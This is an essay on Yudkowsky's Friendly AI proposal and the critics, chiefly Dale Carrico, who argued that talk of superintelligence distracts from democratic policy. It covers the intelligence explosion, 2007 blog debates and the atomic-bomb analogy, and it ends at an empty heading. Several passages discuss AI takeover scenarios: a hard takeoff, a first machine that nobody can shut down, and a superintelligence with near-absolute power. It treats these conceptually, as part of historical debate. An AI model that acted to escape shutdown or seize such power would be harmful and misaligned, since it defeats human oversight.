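# Friendly AI and "Robot Gods": does talk of superintelligence distract from ordinary public policy?

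## Friendly AI, the Singularity and the critics who spoke of a "Robot God"

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for a very powerful artificial intelligence designed so that its goals stay good for humanity. Yudkowsky, a self-taught American theorist, published a book-length plan for one in 2001, when the idea had few followers outside some internet mailing lists. People on those lists expected machines to overtake human intelligence within decades, and many hoped the machines would then end ageing and death. Plenty of critics doubted the forecasts, and some also argued that talk of superintelligent machines draws attention, money and authority away from democratic decisions about health, schools, energy and security. Dale Carrico, a lecturer in rhetoric at Berkeley, argued this at the greatest length in the 2000s and mocked the hoped-for machine as a "Robot God".

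### The intelligence explosion

The argument behind Friendly AI goes back to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual task. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so this machine could improve on its own design. The improved machine would be a better designer still, and would improve the design again. After enough rounds the machines leave human intelligence far behind and people lose control of the pace, because a new version arrives before anyone has understood the last. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention anyone need make, provided it was "docile enough" to explain how to control it. (The proviso often drops out when people quote him; Current Affairs' *The Singularity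 Prophets*, a hostile essay on the subject from 2020, has it in full.)

Good's definition doesn't specify how long each round of improvement takes. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, machines could get better for decades without any explosion. Yudkowsky thought progress would be fast, and in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) he pointed to the speed of transistors compared with neurons, the ease of adding hardware and the machine's ability to rework itself. A slow takeoff would last months or years, while in a "hard takeoff" the machine would reach superintelligence within weeks or hours. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field.

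Yudkowsky planned for the hard takeoff, partly because he thought it the most likely case and partly as a matter of engineering caution. He wrote that someone designing a toll bridge should assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. The equivalent for AI was to assume that nobody can shut down a bad first version, and that restrictions will eventually fail if they depend on the machine staying stupid or misinformed. He therefore wanted a machine that wanted to be friendly. He distinguished three problems: content, or getting a particular decision right; acquisition, or building a machine that can learn what is right; and structure, or building one that wants to learn it. Only structure was specific to Friendly AI. A machine with the right structure could recover from its programmers' mistakes, which he thought were nearly certain.

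Yudkowsky used a rule of thumb about people's wishes to decide what a Friendly AI should do: cause no involuntary pain, death or alteration, do something about these where it sees them, and try to grant requests. A sceptic might object that an AI told to settle the Riemann Hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, could turn the solar system into computer hardware and kill everyone in the process. Yudkowsky replied that the story works only because everyone who hears it immediately recognises the behaviour as unfriendly, and that a machine that fully understood whatever lets people make that judgement would recognise it too. This is a reasonable reply, but in 2001 nobody knew how to give a machine that understanding.

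The talk of gods is easy to understand, because Yudkowsky expected the first superhuman AI to have, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power over the world. A friendly AI might use that power to become what he called a "Sysop", an operating system for all the matter in human space, under which harming an unwilling person would be as impossible as breaking a law of physics. He compared it to a wish-granting genie. He also called the whole scenario a side issue that would be decided by the facts rather than by the programmers.

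Failure would be on the same scale. Yudkowsky took over Bostrom's term "existential risk", meaning a danger that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He noted that with stakes this high, strict arithmetic would give a 0.1 per cent chance of the superhuman scenario as much weight as the certainty of an AI running a city's traffic. He stopped short of endorsing the arithmetic, but still held that planners should look at stakes as well as odds. Much of the later quarrel about distraction is about whether this is a sane way to set priorities.

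Although he was writing about the future of humanity, he saw little role for government. He did not want Congress to turn his text into law, and he expected any rules it did pass to be "completely unworkable", because legislators would write unbreakable commandments like those in science fiction. He thought it better to trust the brightest researchers and support the projects that took friendliness seriously, including his own.

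Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin called this a fundamental error. He too expected a Singularity, the supposed point at which self-improving machines make change too fast to foresee. But in his *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he argued that the most dangerous AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers belonging to corporations and governments. These owners would give the machines their own values of profit or political and military power, whatever the researchers intended. He thought only a public movement and a regulator with enforcement powers could stop them, and he accused Yudkowsky's circle of contempt for the democratic process. So one of the earliest democratic objections to Friendly AI came from someone who wanted more political debate about superintelligence, which is nearly the opposite of calling it a distraction.

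### The Singularity and the end of death

The "SIAI" in Hibbard's title was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the non-profit organisation that published Yudkowsky's plan and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It was founded in July 2000, according to a note in *The Plan to Singularity*, an early strategy document. *The Plan to Singularity* set 2010 as the target date for the Singularity and added that 2005 would be better.

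People meant different things by the Singularity. Yudkowsky meant the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who was much more famous than Yudkowsky, meant a period of technological change so rapid that it permanently transforms human life, and he expected it around 2045. He based his confidence on trends. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religious-studies scholar Robert Geraci describes how Kurzweil treated Moore's Law, the steady doubling of computing power, as one case of a wider law of accelerating returns that pushes every orderly system into exponential growth.

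A singularitarian, in the usual sense, is someone who thinks a technological singularity is likely and that steering it is urgent. *Singularitarianism*, a page on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky started, credits the term to a writer called Mark Plus. Yudkowsky's *Singularitarian Principles* (2000) set a stricter test, requiring singularitarians to work to bring the Singularity about as well as believe in it. He insisted that it was a natural event which people would cause with technology, and he asked anyone with a religious motive to mention it at most once. But another principle, titled "Apotheosis", held out the prospect of endless growth and "life without bound, without end" for every human being. He allowed that this might not happen, because superintelligences with no reason to be fond of people might break them up for spare atoms.

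Much of this came out of transhumanism, the movement for using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Transhumanists hoped that medicine might slow or reverse ageing, and that cryonics, the freezing of people after death, might preserve them until doctors could revive them. Their boldest hope was "uploading", or copying a mind into a computer. Geraci recounts that Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec both argued that a person is a pattern in the brain, so a faithful copy would be as good as the original. They also thought that, with enough computing power, machines might bring back the dead as simulations.

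### The critics

Carrico knew these people firsthand. From 2004 to 2008 he was a fellow of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism, which republished his attacks on its website. His argument that talk of superintelligence displaces democratic policy was serious, but he chose words that would sting. In *Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?*, posted on his blog Amor Mundi on 31 October 2007, he described Yudkowsky as an "authoritarian High Priest awaiting the arrival of the Robot God". "Robot God" was a critic's joke about what singularitarians wanted, not their own term. Carrico's "Robot Cult" was a similar jibe, of a kind Yudkowsky had been rejecting for years. When someone on a mailing list suggested renaming the believers "Eliezerarians", Yudkowsky (2000) told him to wash out his mouth with soap and said, "This is not a cult."

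Carrico wrote from the left, but he had readers on the other side. A blog post at The New Atlantis, an American journal with a conservative view of technology, called the label "Robot Cultists" ill-advised and the comparison with cults mostly wrong, but called one of his rants "pretty much spot-on". It also said that transhumanists cared more about improving the body than about robots. The movement was less uniform than its critics made it sound. One commenter disagreed with the post, writing that without AI to do the hard inventing, "the party is over". A cryonicist answered that this did not speak for him, and called the faith in AI a delusion.

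The journal's own objection to Friendly AI was philosophical. It published an essay by the political scientist Charles T. Rubin, "Machine Morality and Human Responsibility", and then a response, *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*. *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a robot minding a child who asks for ice cream. The child wants it and it causes no involuntary pain or death, so under Yudkowsky's rule of thumb the robot should provide it. But sugar and fat carry risks, as does too little fat, and perhaps the child is miserable and nothing else will help. To be sure of acting well, the robot would first have to settle open questions in medicine, child psychology and the law. Harder cases, such as a gunman who may be a policeman, involve conflicts of value that computing cannot resolve. On this argument, nobody could guarantee that a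 robot would behave ethically unless the open questions in ethics had already been settled.

This reply is only half fair to Yudkowsky. He had said himself that theorising about friendly content was worse than useless without a machine able to learn and correct itself, and he never meant to supply a finished list. The remaining problem is that people disagree about what is good, so what a machine learns from them depends on whose views it learns.

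The journal's response considers whether the subject is a waste of time and gives two reasons why it is not. The advocates had money, university posts and a growing audience, so their errors needed answering. The United States was also already deploying military machines with some autonomy, which made the morals of machines a practical matter.

Other critics saw religious ideas in these predictions. Geraci calls the genre "Apocalyptic AI", and it closely resembles ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In those stories, good people suffer in a corrupted world, but God will soon defeat evil and found a new kingdom, which the faithful will enter in glorified bodies. In Moravec and Kurzweil, people suffer because their bodies are slow, forgetful and mortal. Evolution takes the role of God and will soon bring a new world, where the saved live on as software. Geraci also looks at Japan, where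 Buddhist and Shinto ideas gave robots a place in public life without any such story, so robotics does not depend on apocalyptic beliefs.

A forecast can resemble the Book of Revelation and still be true, and Geraci does not claim otherwise. He sets aside whether the predictions are plausible and asks how they shape public debate and the reasons for funding research. He draws mainly on Kurzweil and Moravec, who treat progress as more or less inevitable. Yudkowsky, who thought that a careless design could kill everyone, fits the pattern less well. Later scholars took the comparison in other directions. Syed Mustafa Ali, for example, writing in the same journal as Geraci, ties fears of existential risk from AI to race and to what he calls "white crisis".

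The sociologist James Hughes made the religious comparison from inside the movement, in a talk at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in September 2007, published as *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* He told singularitarians that they showed a millennialist bias by admitting that the machine might be catastrophic and then assuming it would arrive like Christ with a host of angels. Hughes thought the danger was real, but he objected to expecting a few programmers "in their shorts" to save the world while everyone neglected arms control, diplomacy and other ordinary tools for reducing risk.

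### Distraction from what?

People who call superintelligence a distraction can mean either of two things, and they often conflate them. Carrico's version is that it distracts from ordinary policy. In *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology*, Carrico (2007) wrote that there is nothing to gain in giving up "the urgencies of today" for an idealised future when so many basic needs go unmet. On this view, the neglected problems are health care, poverty or the environment, and most of them have nothing to do with computers.

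The other version concerns the present harms of AI itself. In 2020, Current Affairs listed many of them: search results that demean Black women, face recognition that states can use against ethnic minorities, and a median wage of $2.75 an hour for the online workers who label training data. It complained that those who predict superintelligence said almost nothing about these harms. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the more measured of them, gave algorithmic bias a handful of pages in a 300-page book. Philosophers routinely treat the topics separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* has separate sections on privacy, manipulation, bias and employment, and discusses superintelligence last.

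The two claims call for different evidence, and one can be true without the other. If talk of superintelligence crowds out schools and hospitals, the loss should show in public budgets and in how legislatures spend their time. If it crowds out attention to AI's present harms, the loss should show in AI policy, research and journalism. A government might neglect biased algorithms and still run its hospitals exactly as before. Someone who makes the claim about present harms may also want far more public attention for AI, which Carrico's version gives no reason to want. One advocate, the investor Peter Thiel, did propose shifting attention from ordinary policy to AI. Current Affairs quotes him as saying that people spend "way too much time thinking about climate change" and way too little thinking about AI.

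In 2007 none of this had much effect on government. Hughes told the Summit that he wanted futurists to "come in from the cold" and influence public policy. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, published some years after its writer first interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008, placed him among smart people who believe preposterous things. That changed in the following decade. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking publicly supported the concern, and Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark presented it at United Nations headquarters. Musk and Sam Altman founded OpenAI with the stated aim that general AI should benefit everyone, and Microsoft invested a billion dollars in it. Hillary Clinton wrote that her staff had dreaded her bringing up "the rise of the robots"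 at an Iowa town hall, and that perhaps she should have. By 2026 AI had become capable enough that fewer people found the subject funny, and both the White House and the United Nations were dealing with it.

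## Carrico's argument that talk of superintelligence displaces democratic policy

Carrico objected to what he called "superlative" talk about technology. In *More on Superlativity (The Exchange Continues)* (2007), on his blog Amor Mundi, he said that people who talk this way dwell on an idealised distant future and neglect the futures that might grow out of present problems. He also said that they give technology the kind of meaning that others find in religion, and that they identify with one particular future when they ought to be deliberating about it with everyone else. He did not object to every forecast of large change. Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist who argued with him at length in the blog's comments, once accused him of not believing that technology could transform the world, and Carrico answered that of course it could.

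Richard Jones, a physicist who advised a British research council on nanotechnology, borrowed the idea in *We will have the power of the gods*, an October 2007 post on his blog, Soft Machines. He wrote that people in such conversations usually start with a real and promising technology, skip the questions it raises now, and go straight to the most radical version anyone has imagined, without asking whether that version is plausible.

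### The argument in steps

Carrico never numbered the steps of his argument, and they can be hard to find. (Readers told him that his critique was too abstruse, he reported on Amor Mundi, and also that he wrote more clearly when he was testy.) His posts of 2007 to 2009 and a journal essay of 2013 together give roughly this:

1. Attention, money and political effort are limited, and present problems such as treatable disease, poverty and war already need more of them than they get.
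2. People decide through politics who pays for a technology, who bears its risks and who benefits. No invention can make those decisions for them.
3. Superlative talk offers imagined technologies as a way around those decisions.
4. The talk has influence far beyond the small groups of people who believe it.
5. Under that influence, people neglect present problems and misjudge present technologies.
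6. They gain nothing in exchange. Superlative talk helps nobody solve a present problem, and if a great breakthrough ever comes, it will come out of many small struggles over present technologies.

Conclusion: anyone who wants technology to benefit everybody should keep superlative talk out of policy and work on the problems at hand.

Few people would dispute the point about limited effort. Carrico (2013) stated it generally in *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*: "every pursuit has among its costs the other pursuits we might have tried instead." Economists call this opportunity cost. In Amor Mundi's *Ten Things You Must Fail To Understand If You Want To Be* (2012), he told transhumanists more bluntly that wishing for magic was not brave when so many real problems needed the effort.

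Carrico told Anissimov that the technical means to end poverty already existed, and that greed, laziness and short-sightedness stood in the way. Jamais Cascio, a Californian futurist in the same discussion, gave the example of enthusiasts who said nobody need worry about water or energy, because nanotechnology would let people pave the deserts with solar panels and use the power to desalinate seawater. Cascio pointed out that access to water and energy is a political and economic problem, so new machinery wouldn't solve it, and that the plan would never get past its first environmental review. Technology can make the politics easier, since a government that refuses to buy an expensive treatment may well buy a cheap one, but somebody still has to decide to buy it.

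James Hughes, who knew the movement from inside, wrote that plenty of "bourgeois" futurists expected technology to end scarcity without any need for public policy. Carrico quoted the remark in Amor Mundi's *james hughes flogs for robot cult* (2009). The same attitude appears in "The Gentle Seduction", a 1989 short story by Marc Stiegler that transhumanists were fond of. Its heroine acquires rejuvenation pills, genius pills and robot bodies from catalogues, and Carrico complained on Amor Mundi that this reduced progress to shopping. Yudkowsky's low opinion of Congress also fits this attitude, whereas Hughes called for arms control and diplomacy.

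### Three hopes and the public goods behind them

Theologians have traditionally described God as all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good. In October 2007 Carrico recast each of these attributes as a technological hope and paired each hope with an ordinary public good. In the 2013 essay he also matched the hopes to areas of policy.

| Attribute of God | Superlative hope | Public good (2007) | Area of policy (2013) |
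|---|---|---|---|
| Omniscience | Superintelligence | Tested knowledge | Network security and usable software |
| Omnipotence | Superlongevity, later "supercapacitation" | Consensual health care | Medical research and access to care |
| Omnibenevolence | Superabundance | Common wealth | General welfare |

"Tested knowledge" here is Carrico's "warranted assertibility", meaning beliefs that people have good grounds to assert. Consensual health care is treatment that people choose freely and with good information. Common wealth is what a society jointly pays for and holds.

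Carrico thought each hope draws on both the religious idea and the public good. The hope for long life, for example, gets its passion from the ancient wish to escape death, and it looks reasonable because medicine does lengthen lives. But someone who sees medicine as a way to become immortal starts to treat it as a private project to escape death, and loses sight of the research grants, hospitals and rules of consent that make it work. In his words, the superlative term "disavows, and deranges, while depending on" the ordinary one.

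In 2013 Carrico called this displacement "commandeering", and listed basic health care, education, economic policy and security policy among the things commandeered. This is his plainest statement of the claim. He went on to explain how superlative hopes take over software, medicine and welfare, but he only listed education and did not describe a superlative version of it.

Carrico's scheme is neat but partly forced. Superlongevity, such as living for a thousand years, is not much like being all-powerful, which may be why he later replaced it with "supercapacitation", meaning vastly increased powers in general. Friendly AI fits worst, because Carrico filed it under omniscience, while Yudkowsky's main worry was that a machine could know nearly everything and still not be good.

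Carrico also thought the hopes were incoherent, because theologians have never reconciled God's attributes. A being that can do anything seems unable to know everything in advance, and a being that knows of every horror and could prevent it does not look benevolent. These old problems about an infinite God don't apply to a machine that is merely far cleverer than people, which is all Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires.

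Anissimov accepted the three terms. In 2009 he called them "a perfect summary of what we want and need" and presented them as goals that civilisation would probably reach if it kept progressing. Carrico replied that if Anissimov only wanted better medicine, software and manufacturing, so did everybody, and nobody needed to join a movement for it. If he wanted something else, he was using medicine's good reputation to promote a project at odds with it. But a person can also want the same things as ordinary doctors, only much more of them, and therefore favour different research. Carrico had nearly conceded this two years earlier on Amor Mundi, where he wrote that the immortalists might at least increase medical research in ways that improved health care for all.

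### "Technology" and "The Future"

Carrico's 2013 essay makes seven distinctions. He separates particular technologies from "technology" in general, progress towards a chosen end from progress as destiny, and mainstream futurology from its superlative extreme. He also separates transhumanists from the conservatives who oppose them in the name of nature but who, he says, tend to believe the same inflated promises. The others separate transhumanism from academic criticism of humanism, futurist ideas from futurist subcultures, and an open future from "The Future". His argument about public policy needs only the three distinctions about technology in general, mainstream futurology and "The Future".

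Carrico argues that there are only particular tools and techniques, which people fund, test, sell, regulate, repair and throw away, and no such thing as technology in general. So nobody can sensibly be for or against technology, and it can't accelerate as a whole. Some lines of research speed up while others stall. He thinks that people who talk about technology advancing by itself stop noticing who makes the choices, and that this usually suits those who prefer to make them without debate.

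This is a good objection to Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, but it does little to undermine Good's intelligence explosion, which concerns a single technology and could happen even if medicine and energy made no progress. Carrico also scorned the idea that faster chips would lead to superintelligence, and thought a growing pile of sand or abacuses was about as likely to do so. That view has aged badly, since the AI of the 2020s came largely from using far more computing power.

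Carrico uses "mainstream futurology" to mean the trends and scenarios that consultants, advertisers and think tanks sketch for clients. In his view, superlative futurists take the exaggerations in this work further and make them articles of faith. He saw no clean break between the two, and Carrico (2015) was delighted when Jones, in a later reading of his work, stressed the continuity.

Carrico used "The Future" to mean one group's present hopes and fears projected forward. He contrasted this with "futurity", the openness that comes from living among people who want different things. He adapted the idea of futurity from the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who thought every human act begins something whose consequences nobody can know in advance.

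### From talk to policy

P2P Foundation's *The necessary critique of transhumanism* reprints Carrico's summary of how a small group's talk affects everyone else. Part of the effect is emotional. Disruptive technical change already makes some people feel helpless and others feel that anything is possible, and he thought superlative talk increased both the panic and the greed when people most needed to think clearly.

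Stories about apocalypse or immortality attract attention partly because they are easier to tell than one about the toxicity of very small particles. As Jones remarked on Soft Machines, extreme visions are also easier to sell to a television commissioning editor. Think tanks then make the stories look respectable. Carrico's examples on Amor Mundi (2009) included his former think tank, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.

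Talk of acceleration also encourages deference. If change is too fast for ordinary people to follow, and the stakes are enormous, it seems sensible to leave decisions to the few who claim to understand. Carrico called this an alibi for bypassing democracy. Eighteen years later, James O'Sullivan made much the same charge in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* against technology "prophets" who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe.

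Carrico expected those already in power to gain most. He thought that people who fear for humanity's survival look for huge, centrally run projects such as geoengineering, and he compared their language with that of the war on terror. He didn't think this required bad intentions. Amor Mundi's *Superlativity as Anti-Democratizing* (2007) accepts Anissimov's word that he is an ardent democrat, but argues that sincere democrats can still help the powerful if they habitually treat political questions as technical ones. This makes the charge fairer but harder to test, because no transhumanist's honest denial can count against it.

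Carrico also argued that transhumanists form a subculture around the outcomes they hope for. Someone whose sense of self depends on one outcome can't easily bargain with people who want another, and may hear criticism as persecution. Giulio Prisco, a transhumanist who often commented on the blog, lent support to this point in the comments under Amor Mundi's *Superlative Church* (2007). He compared Carrico's attitude with homophobia because, he said, it excluded people from politics over an irrelevant private preference. Still, trade unionists and environmentalists also identify with the futures they want, and they regularly bargain with people who want different ones.

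### Distraction and distortion

Carrico made two charges against talk of superintelligence. The weaker is that it distracts people. In a passage reprinted in P2P Foundation's *The political critique of superlativism*, he wrote that talk of mind-uploading and superintelligence diverts attention from real problems that are already difficult to explain to laypeople. The stronger charge is that it distorts their judgment. Even people who give present technology enough attention misjudge it, because they see it as the first instalment of something grander.

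Prisco denied that his hopes distorted anything. He said the Robot God had nothing to do with health care or network security, so he saw no reason it would affect his views on either. Carrico answered on Amor Mundi with three examples.

One of Carrico's examples was word processors that correct things that aren't wrong. He took it from Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, whose *One Half a Manifesto* had attacked a set of interlocking beliefs he called cybernetic totalism. Carrico argued that programmers let today's programs overrule the writer because they look forward to machines with real judgement. Perhaps some do, but plenty of writers like having their typing errors fixed, which explains the feature without any faith in AI. Prisco, who expected real AI fairly soon, said he hated automatic correction and always switched it off.

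Carrico also used medicine as an example, where he said fantasies and fears of immortality confuse the ethics of genetic treatment. He expected Prisco to accept the case of opponents of the research who complain that scientists are "playing God". In 2009 Carrico added that such talk had helped to keep money from medical work that might save lives, but he did not name any project that had lost funding.

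Carrico's best example was nanotechnology. When officials gave out public money or considered new rules, people fought over whether the word meant present work at very small scales or the molecular factories that Eric Drexler had imagined. The answer affects who gets the money and which dangers the rules cover, so a fanciful definition could do harm. Jones, who knew the field professionally, agreed that superlative talk distorts discussion of existing technologies. But Carrico did not cite a specific grant or rule that had gone wrong.

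### Why he studied a fringe

Carrico wrote constantly about transhumanists, although by his own count their organisations had gathered no more than a few thousand members in over twenty years. He explained on Amor Mundi that they influenced public debate out of proportion to their numbers because their ideas suited people in power. He also thought they showed ordinary beliefs in concentrated form. He compared studying them to reading Ayn Rand to understand free-market politics, since she states the creed without qualification, even though the officials who carry out the policies may never have read her novels. The Extropians, a libertarian wing of transhumanism, had interested him mainly as a symptom of the 1990s technology boom.

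Carrico also had a historical reason. In the summary that P2P Foundation reprints, he wrote that most of the reactionary movements that have threatened modern societies began as small groups of cocksure young men who thought they held the keys to history. The next decade showed that he was right not to assume a small group would stay small.

But the comparison with Rand weakens Carrico's charge that talk of superintelligence displaces democratic policy. If transhumanists are a symptom of a wider habit of overpromising, then consultants, advertisers and ministers would have that habit anyway, and silencing the transhumanists wouldn't return any attention to hospitals. Carrico has to show that transhumanist talk is a cause of the displacement, and close reading of stories, blogs and manifestos is much better at showing similarities than causes.

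### If superintelligence is possible and near

Carrico wrote on Amor Mundi that he didn't entirely discount the "5% risk" from superintelligence that his opponents liked to quote. But he thought they had made the number up, and he invented a rival danger to show how easy this was. In his example, Professor Zed is brewing "goofog" in a secret jungle laboratory, and it has a 5 per cent chance of killing a billion people. A billion dollars for an institute to stop it would then seem a bargain, and if a billion deaths didn't persuade people, the figure could be raised to five billion. Carrico objected that neglected diseases, renewable energy and a basic income meanwhile go without funding.

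The parody works against a made-up danger, but not if there are independent reasons to think the danger is real. Carrico declined to discuss whether there were any because he thought singularitarians weren't serious enough as scientists to deserve it. A commenter on Amor Mundi told him that showing a belief to be dangerous if false doesn't show that it is false.

Much of Carrico's argument would hold even if superintelligence were feasible and near. Effort would still be limited, and as long as people remained in charge, politics would still settle who owned the machines and who bore the risk. Carrico expected, much as Hibbard had, that only corporations and the military would have the resources to build a superintelligence. Crediting today's software with judgement it lacks would still be a mistake, although seeing that software as an early version of something much more powerful would no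 longer be a distortion.

The contrast between real and imagined problems fails if superintelligence will arrive in a few years. It would then be a present problem that warrants public effort in the same way a hospital or a power station does, and neglecting it would have an opportunity cost too. People would also get something in return for thinking about it.

Carrico's reason, given in a passage that P2P Foundation reprints, was that he felt "absolutely certain" any great breakthrough would take shape through piecemeal struggles among the people affected. He added that futurists' abstract arguments from years before would not make any of those struggles clearer. The first claim is plausible if development is gradual, because people can fight over research money, safety rules and jobs as each question comes up. A hard takeoff lasting hours would leave them no time to do so. The second claim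 is hard to believe on any timetable, since some precautions, like a town's flood wall, take years to prepare and have to be discussed before the danger arrives. Carrico's fallback was that people already working on malware and automated weapons would deal best with whatever real risk there was.

Carrico's certainty about breakthroughs is also a forecast, although he was dismissive of forecasts. When a reader accused him of making predictions about another technology, Carrico (2015), in *Anti-Futurological Critique in a Nutshell*, replied that he was only describing the present. But he had made a prediction in October 2007, when he wrote that he suspected Robot Gods would still be on the science-fiction shelves in twenty years, and that it was absurd to expect majorities to back Yudkowsky's project by name. With less than a year of that period left, no electorate has voted for Friendly AI,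 but superintelligence is no longer confined to science fiction.

Whether talk of superintelligence takes anything away from ordinary policy doesn't depend on how near superintelligence is. It is a factual question about newspapers, parliaments and budgets, and Carrico didn't try to answer it by counting. He wrote on Amor Mundi in 2009 that the proper question was what made these hopes so desirable and so plausible to the people who held them. A rhetorician can answer that by close reading, but close reading can't show that a health ministry lost time or money. Carrico's own remarks hardly support the claim that the talk diverts public money. In 2007 he accused singularitarians of "hoping to skew budgetary priorities from more urgent needs", which describes only what they wanted. Two years later he was mocking their projects for having no serious grant money.

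## The replies of 2007, and when a future technology deserves policy

Carrico wouldn't discuss whether superintelligence was feasible. In September and October 2007, several readers of his blog tried to make him, and in the comments on a handful of posts they argued about when a technology that doesn't exist yet deserves public effort.

Anissimov replied first, asking whether Carrico accepted that molecular manufacturing, the building of goods atom by atom, was possible. Carrico answered on Amor Mundi that it was logically possible and asked, "So what?", since any number of other outcomes were equally possible. This answer has merit because nobody can prepare for everything that is logically possible, but it doesn't address how probable molecular manufacturing is.

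### Tarleton's question about urgency

In *Still More on Superlativity*, Carrico (2007) answered a comment by Nick Tarleton, who had discovered transhumanism that year. Tarleton replied at length underneath, arguing that the urgency of superintelligence is largely a technical question, which criticism of rhetoric can't settle. He agreed that religious-sounding claims are usually nonsense, but thought there could be exceptions. If superintelligence had a real chance of arriving within a few decades and would transform the world, he argued, society should devote more than negligible resources to thinking about it. He complained that Carrico seemed to have answered "not very urgent" without examining the question.

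Tarleton also thought that politics would matter less if a small group could build such a machine with modest resources. He accepted that the motives of governments and companies deserve more attention when only they can afford the technology. Events have supported Carrico on this point, since the strongest public models of 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which spend billions of dollars on computing.

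Carrico agreed that sudden shifts of power deserved discussion. But he compared singularitarians' technical debates to monks arguing about how many angels fit on a pinhead. A debate can be clever and rigorous and still be about nothing. He thought that superlative talk did its real damage in the present, and that each demand for a technical discussion drew attention away from that damage. He was right that estimating when AI will arrive cannot settle how such talk affects policy now. But the comparison with angels works only if superintelligence is about as unlikely as angels, and judging how likely it is requires technical argument.

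A regular commenter who posted as jimf was more willing to argue about machines. He said that singularitarians had not shown the wider intellectual world that their kind of AI was feasible. When someone asked for technical objections, he recommended the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had argued since the 1960s that human know-how can't be reduced to facts and rules. Jimf thought an AI that worked by manipulating symbols would never happen, while a simulation of a nervous system was less implausible but would need enormous computing power. This was a fairly good guess, since today's leading systems are artificial neural networks that learn from data, though nobody built them by copying a brain. But by guessing, jimf had accepted that Tarleton's question needed an answer.

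In October 2007 Anissimov told transhumanists to drop any attachment to a particular outcome immediately, according to Soft Machines' *The uses and abuses of speculative futurism*, where Jones suspected him of making the movement sound saner than it was. His open embrace of the goals that Carrico mocked came only later, in August 2009. He was less certain about dates than Carrico's jokes suggest. An extract in Fight Aging!'s *Superlongevity, Superintelligence, Superabundance* shows that he thought superintelligence might take decades or longer and saw no guarantee of reaching any of the goals in his lifetime.

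Carrico (2009), in *achievement of superlative futurology*, answered that Anissimov's goals were not really goals, because a goal affects what people do, whereas a wish to live for thousands of years mostly shows other believers that one belongs. Anissimov could point to organisations working on his goals, such as the SENS Foundation, which studies ageing, but Carrico didn't think these organisations were serious. Anissimov's weakest claim was that success was "seemingly inevitable", since people have little to decide about an outcome that will happen anyway.

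### The atomic bomb and the year 1939

The hardest question came from an anonymous commenter, a graduate student interested in utilitarianism and effective charity whom jimf mistook for Anissimov. The student asked in which year it would first have been useful to begin public discussion of nuclear weapons, and asked the same about germ warfare. The student also wondered whether private donors should have paid for climate research before the science was settled, in order to settle it sooner.

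jimf answered that the right year was probably 1939, when Einstein signed his letter to President Roosevelt. He added that the comparison with AI failed, because a nuclear weapon was by then a well-established technical possibility and AI was not.

This overstates what physicists knew. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, only in December 1938, as OSTI's *Leo Szilard* recounts, and the discovery surprised their colleagues. A bomb also needed a chain reaction, in which neutrons from one split atom go on to split others. Some neutrons escape, and uranium or impurities absorb others without fission. If these losses had been too great, a chain reaction would have been impossible, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Chapter II. Statement Of The Problem*, part of the American government's official history of the bomb. Enrico Fermi at first put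 the chance of a chain reaction at 10 per cent and called it remote. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a web page accompanying Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts the exchange.

So Einstein's warning came well before anyone could be sure that the bomb would work. The student still partly agreed with jimf, conceding that a chain reaction in uranium was far fewer engineering steps from a bomb than the human brain was from an AI, and that each uncertain step should make people care less about the result.

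The case of the Hungarian physicist Leó Szilárd bears on whether an earlier start would have helped. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction years before fission was known, and he tried hard to limit the danger. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises the researcher Katja Grace's study of how well he did. MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, had reason to hope for an encouraging answer but didn't get one. Szilárd secretly patented the chain reaction in 1934. It's unclear whether he meant to hide the idea or to interest the military, but the patent did neither. He later persuaded other physicists to hold back sensitive results, until the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie declined to suppress a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. Several powers started weapons programmes after reading it. Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project, but it was so far behind for other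 reasons that this may not have mattered.

Even the letter to Roosevelt may have achieved little. Grace found that it prompted a government committee on uranium, but that the committee doesn't appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme. Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, however, says the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project.

This history is awkward for the student, who had asked about public discussion, because Szilárd had more success with silence and a publication set off the race. The student agreed that if open discussion of AI would speed up development more than it improved precautions, people shouldn't discuss it. The student's better argument was about precautions that don't depend on secret physics. Governments needed rules for securing warheads, a theory of deterrence and a hotline between Washington and Moscow. People could have worked on all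 of these before the first bomb existed, but the two governments set up the hotline only in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how badly they needed it.

### Hughes's middle position

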